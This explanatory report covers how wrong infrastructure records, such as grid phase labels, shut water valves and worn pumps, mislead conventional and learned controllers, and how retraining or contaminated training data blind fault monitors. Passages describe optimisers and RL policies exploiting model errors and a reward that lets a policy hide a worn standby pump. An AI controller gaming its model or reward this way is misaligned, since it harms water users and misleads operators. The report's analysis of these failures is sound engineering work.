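NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Performance Issues Report* (2023) describes an earlier survey that helps explain why new plants have such poor records. NERC asked owners of solar plants for basic equipment settings, and four days before the original deadline only about 6 per cent had replied. Many owners had not kept the information and had to ask manufacturers or consultants. Manufacturers often lose track of a plant once it enters service, and their files may also be out of date because owners can change some settings themselves. One owner,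 with about 4,000 MW of solar plants, replied that its inverter manufacturers had seen no unwanted shutdowns elsewhere, although the same kind of equipment had already been documented in major disturbances.

The same survey found that about a quarter of the plants could shut down if their inverters briefly lost synchronization with the grid, at a threshold that made unnecessary shutdowns more likely. The standard type of grid simulation does not represent this protection, so even if an owner entered every setting correctly, the simulated plant would stay connected when the real one might shut down.

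### Wrong labels on local networks

A more basic problem in local electricity networks is knowing what connects to what. A feeder, the line that carries power from a substation to a neighbourhood, normally has three live conductors, called phases A, B and C. Most homes connect to only one, and utilities need to know which so they can spread demand evenly and keep each phase's voltage within limits.

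Lee, Rehm and colleagues (2022), in *A Novel Power-Band based Data Segmentation Method*, checked the phase labels of 3,961 customers on 13 feeders in North Carolina. They used a year of smart-meter readings, taken every 15 minutes. Two homes on the same phase should see their voltages rise and fall together, but each home's own consumption blurs the pattern. In simplified form,

voltage at the meter = voltage at the transformer − current × resistance of the wire

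When a household turns on an oven, it draws more current and its voltage drops, whatever the neighbours are doing. Lee and colleagues therefore compared two homes' voltages only when both were using little power.

The method flagged 248 labels as suspect. Utility engineers visited the sites and confirmed that 191 were wrong, or 4.8 per cent of all labels. This is a minimum, because they had no reason to visit homes the method had not flagged. A second version, which ignored the existing labels when grouping the meters, led to 215 confirmed errors, or 5.4 per cent, so the first version must have missed some. *Unbalanced Multi-Phase Distribution Grid Topology Estimation and Bus Phase Identification* (2018) states that up to 10 per cent of labels are wrong or unknown in some grids, but this is an assumption for a simulation, not a measurement.

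The errors were also unevenly spread. On the largest feeder, the first version found wrong labels on 80 of 899 meters, almost 9 per cent. Six of the smaller feeders had no confirmed errors. A controller's designer who checked only one of those six would have thought the utility's records were much more accurate than they were.

Records of which transformer supplies which meter were harder to test. Lee and colleagues first flagged 123 meters, and engineers confirmed that 14 had the wrong transformer on record. A stricter filter cut the list to 19 meters, 10 of which had real errors. This spared the engineers about a hundred wasted visits but missed four of the real errors.

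Utilities often know even less about the last stretch of wire to the customer. Reno, Blakely and colleagues (2022), in *IMoFi (Intelligent Model Fidelity)*, a report led by Sandia National Laboratories, say that poor data on this stretch can cause errors of more than 100 per cent in the calculated voltage rise or drop. Some utilities never recorded which phase each customer is connected to, so they have no labels to correct.

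These rates describe one kind of label on networks where nearly every customer has a meter, so they can't be used as error rates for water or railway records. A water utility usually has far fewer pressure sensors than customers, and an error in a recorded valve position or pipe material leaves different traces, if any.

### How good records go bad

Storm repairs are a common cause of wrong phase labels. According to NASPI, a crew restoring power may reconnect a line to a different phase, deliberately or by mistake, and utilities have traditionally relied on the crew's handwritten notes to learn of the change. If a note is missing, customers have no reason to complain, because their power is back on. *Micro-Synchrophasors for Power Distribution Monitoring, a Technology Review* (2016) adds that phases also change during ordinary maintenance and reconfiguration, and that utilities do not always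 track the changes.

Routine work also makes records inaccurate. Lee and colleagues found that utilities often move a working meter from one transformer to another without updating the record. Reno and colleagues describe how hard it is to keep records of rooftop solar current when a utility may receive hundreds of connection requests a day. The installed system may differ from the plan, or start up months later than the database shows. A water crew can create a similar error by forgetting to reopen a valve after repairing a burst main.

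Other records were never complete. In 2018, for example, the work plans for a Massachusetts gas main left out its pressure-sensing lines, and explosions followed.

Organisations can also lose knowledge of equipment that has not changed. When two utilities merge, they have to combine their maps and numbering systems, and a valve matched to the wrong number looks the same in the new database as one matched correctly. A paper drawing may disappear when an office closes, or an engineer may retire without telling anyone that a certain valve has to stay shut. Hauer's account of the western grid shows that even written findings can drop out of use when the group that produced them loses its staff and influence.

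According to Reno and colleagues, errors from all these sources often stay in the database undetected until they cause a problem, because checking a whole network in the field would cost too much.

### What data can reveal and what needs a visit

Routine data can expose an error in a record only if the readings differ from what they would be if the record were right. Errors in phase labels are fairly easy to detect this way because voltages on different phases fluctuate differently, but the result depends on the quality of the readings. PG&E's *EPIC 2.14* (2017) reports that the Californian utility's own method, tested on three feeders, was 95.7 per cent accurate with readings taken every five minutes to a tenth of a volt. Accuracy fell to 89.9 per cent with hourly readings. When the hourly readings were also in whole volts, it fell to 38.8 per cent, barely better than guessing among three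 phases. One utility in the study by Reno and colleagues had meters that measured voltage much more precisely than to the nearest volt, but it dropped the decimals to save storage space.

Some errors don't show up even in excellent data. The transformer method that Lee and colleagues used compares neighbours on the same transformer, so it cannot check a transformer with only one customer. A wrong droop setting doesn't affect the data for most of the year because the grid's frequency stays inside the deadband, where droop has no effect on how a plant behaves. To find the error, an engineer has to read the setting from the plant's controller, test the plant, or wait for a disturbance.

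In the hill zone, pressure readings alone cannot identify the shut valve, but a temporary flow meter on each main would, as would a crew with a valve key. Pipe material is harder to check, because a cast-iron pipe and a plastic one with the same hydraulic resistance produce the same pressures. A utility that doubts its records may have to dig. Vishwakarma (2025), in *Risk-based Renewal Prioritization Models (RPM) for Potable Water Pipeline Infrastructure Systems*, notes that most US water pipes date from the mid-twentieth century, and that the models utilities use to choose which pipes to replace have had only limited real-world testing, often internal. Railway records are similarly hard to check. Normal traffic shows that a set of points moves when a signaller commands it, but not that the asset register lists the right motor or cable route.

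Deliberate tests can reveal some of the differences between a model and the real grid. According to Trudnowski, the Bonneville Power Administration has for more than two decades routinely sent small test signals through its direct-current line and briefly switched in its braking resistor to measure how the western grid swings. Such a test would show that damping is lower than the model predicts, but not which of the thousands of components is modeled incorrectly.

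*Phase Identification in Distribution Networks with Micro-Synchrophasors* (2015) states that only a field crew can establish switch positions and the phases of local lines with certainty, because switches do not always report their status reliably. The crew's findings are certain only until the next repair. Every method that Reno and colleagues tested needed at least a month of meter data, so a label that became wrong during a storm could stay wrong for weeks, even at a utility that checks its records continuously.

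## How does a wrong model become a wrong action?

A wrong entry in a valve database does nothing to the water until a person or a program uses it to decide how hard to run a pump. The simplest version of the problem takes one equation. In the hill zone, let y be the pressure error, which is the measured pressure minus the setpoint, in metres. Let u be the controller's change to the pump speed, in percentage points. From one time step to the next,

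y(k+1) = a·y(k) + b·u(k)

The number a is the share of the error that would remain if the controller did nothing. The number b is the gain, the metres of pressure that one extra point of speed adds. The controller has only an estimate of the gain, b′, from its model. It chooses the change that would bring the next error to zero if the estimate were right:

u(k) = −(a/b′)·y(k)

Substituting this into the first equation gives the real result:

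y(k+1) = a(1 − b/b′)·y(k)

The outcome depends on b/b′, the real gain divided by the estimated gain. In the table, a = 0.95 and the pressure starts 2 metres too high.

| b/b′ | Factor per step | Error at the start and after each of three steps (metres) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 2, 0.95, 0.45, 0.21 | Slow recovery |
| 1 | 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | Perfect correction |
| 1.5 | −0.475 | 2, −0.95, 0.45, −0.21 | Swings that die out |
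| 2.2 | −1.14 | 2, −2.28, 2.60, −2.96 | Swings that grow |

The swings grow once the factor falls below −1, which happens when b/b′ exceeds 1 + 1/a, or about 2.05. The loop is therefore unstable if the model puts the gain at less than about half its real value. Overstating the gain only slows the zone's recovery.

At a ratio of 2.2, the controller causes the instability in this example. With the controller switched off, the error would fade by 5 per cent a step. Real networks also tend to settle by themselves. Taha and Kazma prove that pressures and flows return to steady values after a small disturbance, provided every junction and tank has an open path to a reservoir.

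### How a shut valve can multiply the gain

Suppose the hill zone also had a storage tank at the top. When the pump speeds up, most of the extra water goes into the tank, and the pressure hardly changes. A tank-services manager in Fischetti's *Tall Task* explains that a water tower "acts like a capacitor". If a crew shuts the valve to the tank and nobody records it, the extra water can no longer enter the tank. Walski gives the general rule in *The Most Important Decision* that the pump sets the pressure level in a zone with no tank.

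With the pump and pipe figures used earlier for the hill zone, at a flow of 50 litres per second, one extra point of pump speed raises the outlet pressure by about 0.2 metres with the tank connected and 1.1 metres without it. Losing the tank therefore makes the gain nearly six times as large, far above the threshold ratio of 2.05. In a real zone the increase would be smaller, because leaks and open taps release more water as pressure rises. But the tank also slows changes in pressure, so losing it would reduce a. If a fell to 0.5 while the controller went on using 0.95, swings would grow once the gain ratio passed 1.58, instead of 2.05.

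Some utilities avoid zones without tanks. Eastern Municipal Water District's *Potable Water Hydro-Pneumatic Booster Station Submittal and Design Guidelines* (2023) cites operating difficulties and reliability problems, and prohibits these zones in new developments unless the developer shows that an elevated tank is impossible or unaffordable. An unrecorded valve closure can create such a zone by accident. Walski, Chase and colleagues (2003) explain in *Advanced Water Distribution Modeling and Management* that a simulation can fail with an error when a closed valve cuts part of the network off from every tank and reservoir. An unrecorded closure won't trigger this error, because the valve is still open in the hydraulic model.

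The best evidence that gain errors can destabilise a water network comes from a simulation of conventional control. Galuppini, Creaco and Magni modelled a valve that regulates the pressure halfway along a 10-kilometre pipe in *A Gain Scheduling Approach to Improve Pressure Control in Water Distribution Networks*. They used a standard industrial controller with a predictor to compensate for the 11 seconds a pressure wave takes to travel from the valve to the sensor. In theory the loop could tolerate any increase in gain, assuming that the predictor cancelled the delay perfectly. The predictor can do that only while its own model is right.

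In the detailed simulation, the loop became unstable as soon as the pipe moved away from the conditions the loop was tuned for. The loop's gain changes with flow and valve position, because a valve's effect on pressure grows with the square of the flow and a small movement affects pressure much more when the valve is nearly closed. The valve's limited speed kept the swings from growing without limit, but the pressure and the valve kept oscillating. An operator would see a valve that never stops moving and wears out early.

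Galuppini and colleagues had to slow this controller to about a third of its designed speed to keep it stable. They got better results by recalculating its gain from the measured flow and the valve's resistance curve, which kept the loop stable at full speed in all their tests. They point out that this method still depends on a record, because the resistance curve comes from the manufacturer's experiments and may not match the installed valve.

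### Why optimisation makes model errors worse

A controller that searches for the best plan also tends to pick one whose cost the model underestimates, even when the model's estimates are right on average. Suppose the supervisory layer compares 100 pumping schedules, all of which would really cost $1,000 a day. The errors in the model's cost estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $20. The lowest of 100 such errors is on average 2.5 standard deviations below zero, so the schedule that looks cheapest appears to cost about $950 a day but actually costs $1,000.

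James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their example, which *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, the best-looking of three equally good options looks 0.85 standard deviations better than it is. For a million options the figure is about 4.9, so searching more options increases the overestimate, but slowly. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) gives the general reason. If the same data are used to choose a decision and to score it, the score will on average be at least as good as the decision's real performance, and usually better.

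The disappointment is smaller when the estimates share their errors. By the formula in *Decision System Engineering* (2026), it halves if three-quarters of the error variance is common to all the options. But comparing options does not reveal an error they all share. If the model wrongly shows both mains up the hill as open, for example, it overstates the pressure at the top for every schedule.

Testing a schedule in the model that selected it cannot reveal the mistake either. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found this kind of evaluation in 53 of 55 papers they sampled from a leading management journal, and showed that it can report large benefits that do not exist. Those papers were about business and policy decisions, but the test of the East China voltage agent had a similar weakness.

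A more serious problem than paying $50 more than expected is that the cheapest plan usually lies right at a limit, and the model may have put that limit in the wrong place. Take the hill zone with its unrecorded shut valve and a flow of 60 litres per second. At the old fixed setpoint of 60 metres, the model predicts 32 metres of head in the top streets, but the actual head is 23. Suppose the utility requires at least 20. The old setpoint meets that requirement despite the shut valve, and nobody complains.

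An optimiser calculates that 12 metres of pressure are unnecessary and lowers the setpoint to 48 metres to save electricity. The top streets now get 11 metres, or about 16 psi, which is below the 20 psi minimum in the Illinois rule. The shut valve had been harmless because the old setpoint happened to leave enough margin to offset it, and the optimiser removed that margin.

RL researchers call this model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real plant. The two setpoints fit this definition, since 48 metres is better in the model and 60 metres is better on the hill. The paper proves that, when the set of possible policies is large enough, any useful model that fails to reproduce the real ranking exactly must reverse the order of at least one pair. Limiting the controller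 to a short list of policies does not guarantee safety either.

The theorem does not establish how harmful a reversal is or whether training will find it, but *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) describes exploitation of model errors as typical. Planning only a few steps ahead can help, because prediction errors have less time to build up. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual rewards on a simulated pendulum task, and suggests that a short horizon and replanning at every step were probably the reason. However, a simulated pendulum does not corrode as legacy equipment can, and replanning cannot correct a model's error about a limit that no sensor measures.

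### Conditions outside the training data

A model fitted to data can be accurate on ordinary days and badly wrong on unusual ones. Suppose the hill zone's logs cover flows of up to 50 litres per second, and firefighters open hydrants that raise the flow to 100. With both mains open, the actual head loss between the pump and the top streets is 8.3 metres. A straight line through the losses at 40 and 50 litres per second gives 5.8 metres. Many neural networks extrapolate in much this way because their standard building block, the ReLU, produces functions made of straight pieces.

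The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) explains that a policy trained on a learned model can lead the plant into states that the data did not cover, where the model's predictions fail. This can happen without an outside disturbance such as an opened hydrant. For example, if operators never let the night pressure fall below 50 metres, a policy that lowers it to 40 metres because the model predicts a lower cost will leave the range of the logs on its first night.

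A wider range of training conditions makes surprises less likely, but a policy may still depend on the details of those conditions. *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning* (2026) found that a policy trained extensively on one weather record accounted for most of the gains when its designers tested it on the same record. They expected it to contribute less in unfamiliar weather. They also gave every controller complete measurements and perfect weather forecasts, so they call their results an upper bound.

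Real controllers rarely have complete measurements. The hill zone's controller receives the same flow and outlet pressure readings whether one main is open or both, so it has to choose the same setpoint in both cases. At the evening peak, 48 metres is enough with two mains open, but with only one, it takes 57. Suppose the higher setpoint reduces the reward by 1 unit each evening, a shortage in the top streets reduces it by 50, and the valve is shut on one in every 100 simulated evenings. Choosing 48 then reduces the reward by an average of 0.5 units an evening, and choosing 57 reduces it by 1, so training correctly settles on 48.

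That choice is wrong for this zone, though right for the simulator, because the simulator treats a shut valve as a random event, while a real valve that somebody forgot to reopen stays shut every evening for years. A pressure sensor in the top streets would let the controller tell the two cases apart.

A model that learns from logs can also go wrong when the logs omit a variable. Suppose a factory at the top of the hill phones the control room before it draws a lot of water, and the operators raise the setpoint in response. The pressure in the top streets still falls somewhat. The logs contain the setpoints and the pressures but not the phone calls, so high setpoints appear alongside low pressures. A model fitted to these data may conclude that raising the setpoint lowers the pressure, which makes b′ negative in the basic equation. If b′ has the right size but the wrong sign, b/b′ is −1 and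 the factor is 1.9, so the error nearly doubles at each step until the equipment reaches a limit.

### When two controllers act on the same plant

Suppose two pumping stations supply the hill zone, and each has a controller with a perfectly accurate gain, tuned while the other station ran at a steady speed. If both controllers measure the same 2-metre error, they each apply the full correction, which has the same effect as a single controller with b/b′ = 2. The factor is −0.95, so the pressure swings back and forth with very little damping.

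A small modelling error is then enough to make the swings grow. If the real gain is 10 per cent higher than the value both controllers use, either controller alone would still remove more than 90 per cent of the error in one step, so testing them separately would not reveal a problem. Together they behave like a single controller with a ratio of 2.2, and each swing is 14 per cent larger than the last.

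Training the controllers while both are running may not solve the problem, because each one learns the other's reactions as if they were part of the plant. Suppose both have learned to remove the whole error alone, and the utility retrains them every month on the previous month's logs. In the first month they overcorrect together. Each controller then learns from those logs that the error would disappear without its help, because the other station was removing it. After retraining, neither controller acts, and errors fade by only 5 per cent a step. In the next month's logs, each controller's neighbour does nothing, so both learn to remove the whole error again.

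In this simple case, retraining one controller at a time would break the cycle. The first to retrain would learn to do nothing, and the other would keep removing the error correctly. But the zone would then depend on a single station, and the idle controller's model would be wrong as soon as that station shut down for maintenance. Coordination is harder if the stations belong to different companies, or if a valve thought to be closed is open and has joined two zones into one.

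Conventional controllers interfere with each other too. In the 1996 blackout, automatic generation control added to the load on strained lines. But its logic was fixed, so engineers could in principle have included it in their simulation. When an owner regularly retrains a learned controller, the system that neighbouring controllers act on keeps changing.

### Is a conventional controller any safer?

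The basic equation gives the same result whether b′ came from a neural network or an engineer's handbook. The two cases differ mainly in how much room the designer leaves for error. Suppose an engineer knows the records are poor and programs the controller to make only half the calculated correction. The factor becomes a(1 − b/2b′), and the swings do not grow until the ratio reaches about 4.1. At a ratio of 2.2, the original controller is unstable, but the cautious one removes about 90 per cent of the error in one step. However, the cautious controller recovers more slowly when the model is right, with 47.5 per cent of the error remaining after one step instead of none.

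An RL policy trained in a simulator with a single fixed gain tends to lack the caution that a conventional engineer would have added, because full correction earns the most reward there. Varying the gain during training can restore some of that caution. A conventional optimiser that uses the same faulty model will also run the plant too close to its limits, so this danger comes from optimisation in general. Learning increases the danger by making such optimisation possible on plants too complicated for older methods.

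Learned policies are also harder to inspect. In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) trained a small neural network to balance a pendulum on a moving cart. The network uses 561 adjustable numbers to turn four readings into a motor voltage. A standard linear controller for the same task needs four adjustable numbers, one for each reading. An engineer who knows how the linear controller responds to a 1-degree tilt also knows how it responds to 2 degrees, up to the motor's limits. The network's response can change slope in many places, so engineers learn little about its behaviour elsewhere by testing it in normal conditions.

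Xu and Tran trained one version on a detailed model of their apparatus and another on a simplified model that left out friction and some of the rotational energy. Both versions balanced the pendulum in simulation. The second also balanced it when tested on the detailed model, although the cart strayed slightly outside its permitted range. The second version failed on the real apparatus, while the version trained on the detailed model tolerated small mismatches. The test on the better model had therefore given only a faint warning of the failure. Xu and Tran note that the usual conventional controllers all work well on this kind of apparatus, so the second version did not fail because the apparatus was too difficult to control.

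RL can also be the better choice when the model is poor. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2026) reviews earlier comparisons of RL with predictive control. In a study of adaptive cruise control, the two performed about equally when the model error was small, and RL did better when it was large. On another cart and pendulum, predictive control did better if engineers could measure the unknown parameters, and RL did better once the remaining error passed a break-even point. RL can gain this advantage only if its training includes the effects that the model leaves out, which training in the same faulty simulator does not.

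Several designs use learning only to correct or tune another controller. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the command from a conventional controller, which keeps the machine stable from the first training run, with one from an RL policy, which corrects for errors in that controller's model. Because the policy has less to learn, it can be smaller and needs less data. Another approach keeps predictive control and uses RL to adjust its parameters. According to *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025), the result can be optimal under mild conditions even though the predictive model remains inaccurate. In the hill zone, such a controller could learn to keep a few extra metres of pressure at the evening peak without ever identifying the shut valve. It would still need a sensor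 in the top streets to show that the extra pressure was necessary.

Schulte and colleagues propose a test to decide whether learning is worth trying. They simulate an ordinary predictive controller and an ideal one that knows every disturbance in advance, then calculate how much the extra knowledge would save. If the ordinary controller costs 100 and the ideal one 95, better knowledge can cut the cost by at most 5 per cent, and the existing model is probably good enough. If the saving is large, they check whether the model's errors follow a pattern that a program could learn or are random noise. But they estimate the range of possible disturbances from measured data. If the hill zone's logs contain no night when one main had to carry all the water, the model could pass the test even though the other main is still shut.

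## Why can a failure stay hidden while the readings look normal?

A feedback controller corrects for wear in the same way as it corrects for a change in demand, so the reading it holds at the setpoint is a poor guide to the condition of the equipment. Take a new pump that holds the required pressure at 80 per cent of full speed. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that all the pressure comes from the pump and that flow has no effect on it. The pump's head then varies with the square of its speed, so at 80 per cent speed it supplies 0.8², or 64 per cent, of the head it could supply at full speed. If wear removes a fraction w of the head at any given speed, the controller raises the speed s until

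s² × (1 − w) = 0.64

At full speed, s = 1 and w = 0.36, so the controller can hold the pressure until the pump has lost 36 per cent of its head. The power figures in the table use the rule that a pump's power varies with the cube of its speed.

| Head lost to wear | Speed | Pressure (% of setpoint) | Increase in power | Spare head at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 100 | 0% | 56% |
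| 10% | 84% | 100 | 17% | 41% |
| 20% | 89% | 100 | 40% | 25% |
| 30% | 96% | 100 | 71% | 9% |
| 36% | 100% | 100 | 95% | 0% |
| 40% | 100% | 94 | 95% | None |

Suppose wear reduces the pump's head by 3 per cent of its original value each year. The pressure record stays flat for 12 years and then begins to fall, but the reserve shrinks from the start. Before the end of the seventh year, the pump could no longer supply 25 per cent more head for a fire, although the pressure on every ordinary day would still be normal.

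Speed and power show the loss long before pressure does. Beebe's *Condition Monitoring Methods for Pumps* describes a variable-speed pump that ran at 1,490 revolutions per minute when new. After internal leakage increased, it needed 1,660 to do the same work, and its power rose 31 per cent, from 325 to 425 kilowatts (kW). The cube rule alone would give 38 per cent. Beebe estimated the power from the pump's curves because a steam turbine drove the pump, so there was no electricity use to measure.

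The most useful reading depends on what the controller adjusts. If a pump runs at constant speed and a valve throttles its output, the valve opens further as the pump wears, so the valve's position is the most useful reading. Speed, power and valve position also change with demand, so an engineer has to compare readings taken at the same flow and pressure.

### Leaks, blockages and faults that cancel out

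In *Fault compensation effect in fault detection and isolation*, Bartyś (2021) simulated a tank whose controller adjusts the inflow to keep the water level steady. If the tank leaks, the controller lets in more water and the level stays normal, so an operator who watches only the level has no reason to react. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) states generally that feedback weakens a fault's effect, which makes the fault harder to detect.

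The leak does affect other readings. Bartyś compared the inflow with the outflow and the change in level, the outflow with the rate expected at that level, and the inlet valve's position with its command. Together, these checks identified a leak, a partly blocked outlet and a faulty valve in the same simulated tank. The leak grew slowly, and identifying it took about nine hours because each check ignores discrepancies small enough to be noise. Bartyś also assumed that the instruments never fail.

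Without the outflow meter, two faults can hide each other, because a leak lowers the tank's level and a blocked outlet raises it. In a simulation without feedback control, Bartyś made both faults grow at rates that kept the result of the one remaining check close to zero, so the check could not distinguish a tank with both faults from a sound one.

### When retraining makes wear look normal

Many learned monitors predict what the readings should be and raise an alarm when the real ones differ too much. Retraining can remove that difference while the fault remains. *Staying Alive* (2025) tested ways to keep a neural network accurate as equipment changes. A valve leak raised the network's mean squared error from about 0.20 to 1.08, and fine-tuning brought it back to 0.20 with the leak still present. The study measured accuracy rather than alarms, but its results suggest that a monitor relying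 on the updated network's error would have lost its evidence of the leak.

In the pump example, suppose a monitor raises an alarm when the speed is more than 2 percentage points above the model's prediction for that flow and pressure. If the utility retrains the model every month, the speed never exceeds the prediction by more than about 0.2 points, and no alarm sounds in 12 years. If the utility keeps the original model from when the pump was new, the alarm sounds after about 19 months, when the pump has lost 5 per cent of its head. The utility needs to keep both models, because the retrained one is better for choosing tomorrow's pump speed and the original is better for finding wear.

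*BALLAST* (2026) describes a defence against attacks on industrial control systems that uses a simulated copy of the plant. Its designers found that the copy needs retraining once it differs from the plant by more than about 15 per cent, and they propose updating it with recent logs. A separate alarm compares sensor readings with fixed nominal rates, so updating the copy would not change the alarm's baseline. The designers have not tested this alarm on worn equipment.

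Operators can also train a monitor to treat deterioration as normal. *Model-Free Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Framework in Multivariate Time-Series of Industrial Dynamical Systems* (2024) describes a detector that widens its definition of normal when an operator labels new readings as normal. This is useful when the plant starts a new kind of work, but an operator who sees the right pressure on the screen may also label a failing pump's readings as normal.

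### Detectors trained on faulty data

If a fault was present before training began, a detector may treat it as normal from the start. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured how much bad data this takes. They trained 11 detectors on readings from normal operation of the Secure Water Treatment testbed, a small treatment plant that researchers use to study attacks. Then they added attack readings to the training data as if they were normal and tested the detectors again.

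Each detector's score, from 0 to 1, combines the share of its alarms that were real with the share of attacks it caught. Adding attack readings equal to 1 per cent of the training data cut one detector's score from 0.87 to 0.31 and another's from 0.85 to 0.34. Both judge a new reading by its closest neighbours in the training data, so a few mislabelled attacks can make a similar attack look familiar. The neural network that had scored highest on clean data fell from 0.88 to 0.44.

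Four other detectors' scores fell by less than 0.07 even in their worst test, with up to ten times as much contamination. These detectors rely more on overall patterns in the data, which a few bad readings hardly change. But they started with lower scores, and the most stable of them missed 42 per cent of attack readings even when its training data were clean.

These results come from attacks, and gradual wear may affect detectors differently. Ozbek and colleagues also set each alarm threshold using clean, correctly labelled examples, which a utility with an undiscovered fault would not have. *CLEANet* (Zhang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving less weight to suspicious readings during training, which presumably works only if most of the data are sound.

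In the hill zone, the log begins after somebody shut the valve. Even if it included readings from a pressure sensor in the top streets, a detector trained on the log would classify the low pressure there as normal. It would be more likely to raise an alarm when a crew reopened the valve.

### Estimated readings and incomplete rewards

When an instrument fails, software can estimate its reading from those of other instruments. Engineers call this estimate a soft sensor, and researchers have used soft sensors to keep simulated distillation columns under control after a real sensor failed. Relying on the estimate is dangerous because it depends on a model of the plant.

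Suppose the sensor in the hill zone's top streets correctly reads 23 metres of head at the evening peak, and then its battery dies. Software that assumes both mains are open would replace the missing reading with an estimate of 32 metres. Pressure would appear to improve just as operators lost their only direct evidence of the problem. This example is based on how such estimates work, not on a documented accident. A display that clearly marked the value as an estimate would reduce the danger.

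The reward used to train an RL policy can also leave out the equipment's condition. If the reward penalizes only low pressure and electricity use, the policy scores nearly the same running a pump with no reserve as running one with plenty, apart from the extra power the worn pump uses. With two pumps, the policy might save that power by running the healthier one and leaving the worn one on standby. Nobody would discover how weak the standby pump was until the first pump failed. This too is only an argument, because no experiment has established how often training produces such a policy.

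*Fault-Tolerant Control of Degrading Systems with On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives better evidence that RL can cope with decay without identifying it. The paper tested a policy on a simulated aircraft fuel system with several worsening faults. On average, performance fell more slowly than with all the valves open or all of them closed. The method does not need to detect a fault before adapting to it, which is useful in flight, but a maintenance crew would need some other way to learn that anything was wrong.

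### How a second event exposes a faulty relay

Protective relays are a different case because they rarely have to act. The evidence about them comes from conventional equipment that does not learn. *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid* (Barnes, Mate and Tabarez, 2021) describes a common scheme with a relay at each end of a transmission line. If one relay detects a fault outside the line, it sends a blocking signal that stops the other from tripping. The communications channel carries no signal the rest of the time, so a broken channel looks the same as a working one. If the channel is broken when a fault occurs on a neighbouring line, the blocking signal never arrives, and the relay disconnects a healthy line just after the grid has lost another.

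A different scheme sends its blocking signal continuously and stops it only when the line itself has a fault. If the channel fails, the signal disappears and engineers can find out immediately. The scheme can still have other hidden failures, such as a fault detector stuck in the "on" position.

Such defects have contributed to major blackouts. Barnes and colleagues list the New York blackout of 1977 and a 1995 event in southern Idaho, in which a fault on one line caused a relay to wrongly disconnect a parallel line. A third parallel line then overloaded and tripped, and the grid shed several gigawatts of demand.

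Counts of how often protection contributes to disturbances use different definitions, so their figures do not form a trend. The 75 per cent figure for the 1980s, from *Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages*, included any involvement of relays. Power Magazine reported NERC's finding that protection systems were a causal factor in nearly 45 per cent of larger disturbances in 2007. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) counted misoperations, in which protection fails to trip, trips late or trips when it should not. They occurred in 46 of 70 transmission events in 2023 (66 per cent) and 34 of 60 in 2024 (57 per cent).

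Misoperations make up a much smaller share of all protection operations. NERC recorded 1,085 misoperations in 19,370 operations in 2024, or 5.6 per cent. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* gives a rate of 4.3 per cent for western North America in the last quarter of 2025.

The contrast between 5.6 and 57 per cent suggests that a misoperation can turn a small fault into a reportable event, but chance may explain part of the difference. If an event involves ten independent operations, each with a 5.6 per cent chance of going wrong, there is a 44 per cent chance of at least one misoperation. Also, not every misoperation comes from an existing defect.

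People introduce many of the defects while working on the equipment. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025), which covers part of the eastern US grid, attributes 39 per cent of misoperations from 2020 to 2024 to human errors and 44 per cent to failed components. The human errors included test switches left open after maintenance and settings entered in the wrong relay. In one serious case in 2024, such an error prevented protection from disconnecting a generator during a fault.

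Better equipment and closer reviews appear to reduce misoperations, which fell in ReliabilityFirst's region from 277 in 2016 to 133 in 2024. Modern digital relays test themselves, but Barnes and colleagues note that these tests cannot detect incorrect settings or faults in the relay's input and output circuits. The circuits and settings still need maintenance, during which a technician may forget to restore the original settings.

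A learned controller could expose more of these defects without causing any of them. Barnes and colleagues list switching, overloads and reverse power flows among the conditions that can trigger a faulty relay. An agent like the one in Xinchang changes how lines operate, so it may put the grid into configurations in which nobody has seen the relays work.

### Can a learned monitor find wear before people do?

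Software can in principle detect a hidden failure, because it can compare speed, flow and power every minute, while an engineer may test a pump only once a year. The monitor in the pump example gave its warning more than ten years before the pressure fell. But it needed a reliable flow meter, a record of the pump's speed and a model of the pump in good condition that nobody had since retrained.

Careful measurement under good conditions can reveal a gradual loss of efficiency. *After a Fall in Pump Efficiency, Refurbishment Offers Pay Back* (2025) describes a variable-speed water pump whose efficiency fell from 90.5 to 85.5 per cent over ten years. Engineers found the loss using physics, not machine learning, with the thermodynamic method, which measures how much an inefficient pump warms the water. Repairing the pump reduced its power use by 30 kW.

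The method requires careful measurement because, for a pump that adds 40 metres of head, that fall in efficiency would warm the water by only an extra 0.006°C. According to Beebe, engineers need precise temperature and pressure probes at the pump's inlet and outlet, and the test does not work at low flow. They also need a figure for the pump's original efficiency, which a legacy station may not have.

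Even a sound measurement may not identify the worn part. Beebe describes an 11-stage pump that performed far below its original curve. When engineers took it apart, they found that its internal clearances were unworn, and they eventually found severe erosion in another part of the pump.

The evidence for learned detectors is weaker. The best one that Ozbek and colleagues tested missed about 20 per cent of the attack periods on clean data, even with 44 process variables and labelled attacks for setting its threshold. For most of the other detectors, the researchers split the readings at random, so a test reading could come moments after a training reading, which makes detection easier. These tests don't measure whether a detector would find a slowly wearing pump before the staff did.

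A monitor can also measure how quickly the plant recovers from small disturbances. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) cites growing evidence that recovery slows as a feedback system approaches instability, but adds that a controller's influence makes the exact moment hard to identify. In the pump example, recovery would slow only a little. A controller that removed a pressure error in one step when the pump was new would still remove 81 per cent of it in one step just before the pump reached full speed. Once at full speed, the pump could no longer correct a fall in pressure.

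An early warning is useful only if someone investigates it. Before a fatal subway collision in Washington in 2009, track-circuit alarms had become so common that staff routinely dismissed them. Operators who seldom run a pump by hand may also lose the skill to judge whether a warning is right.

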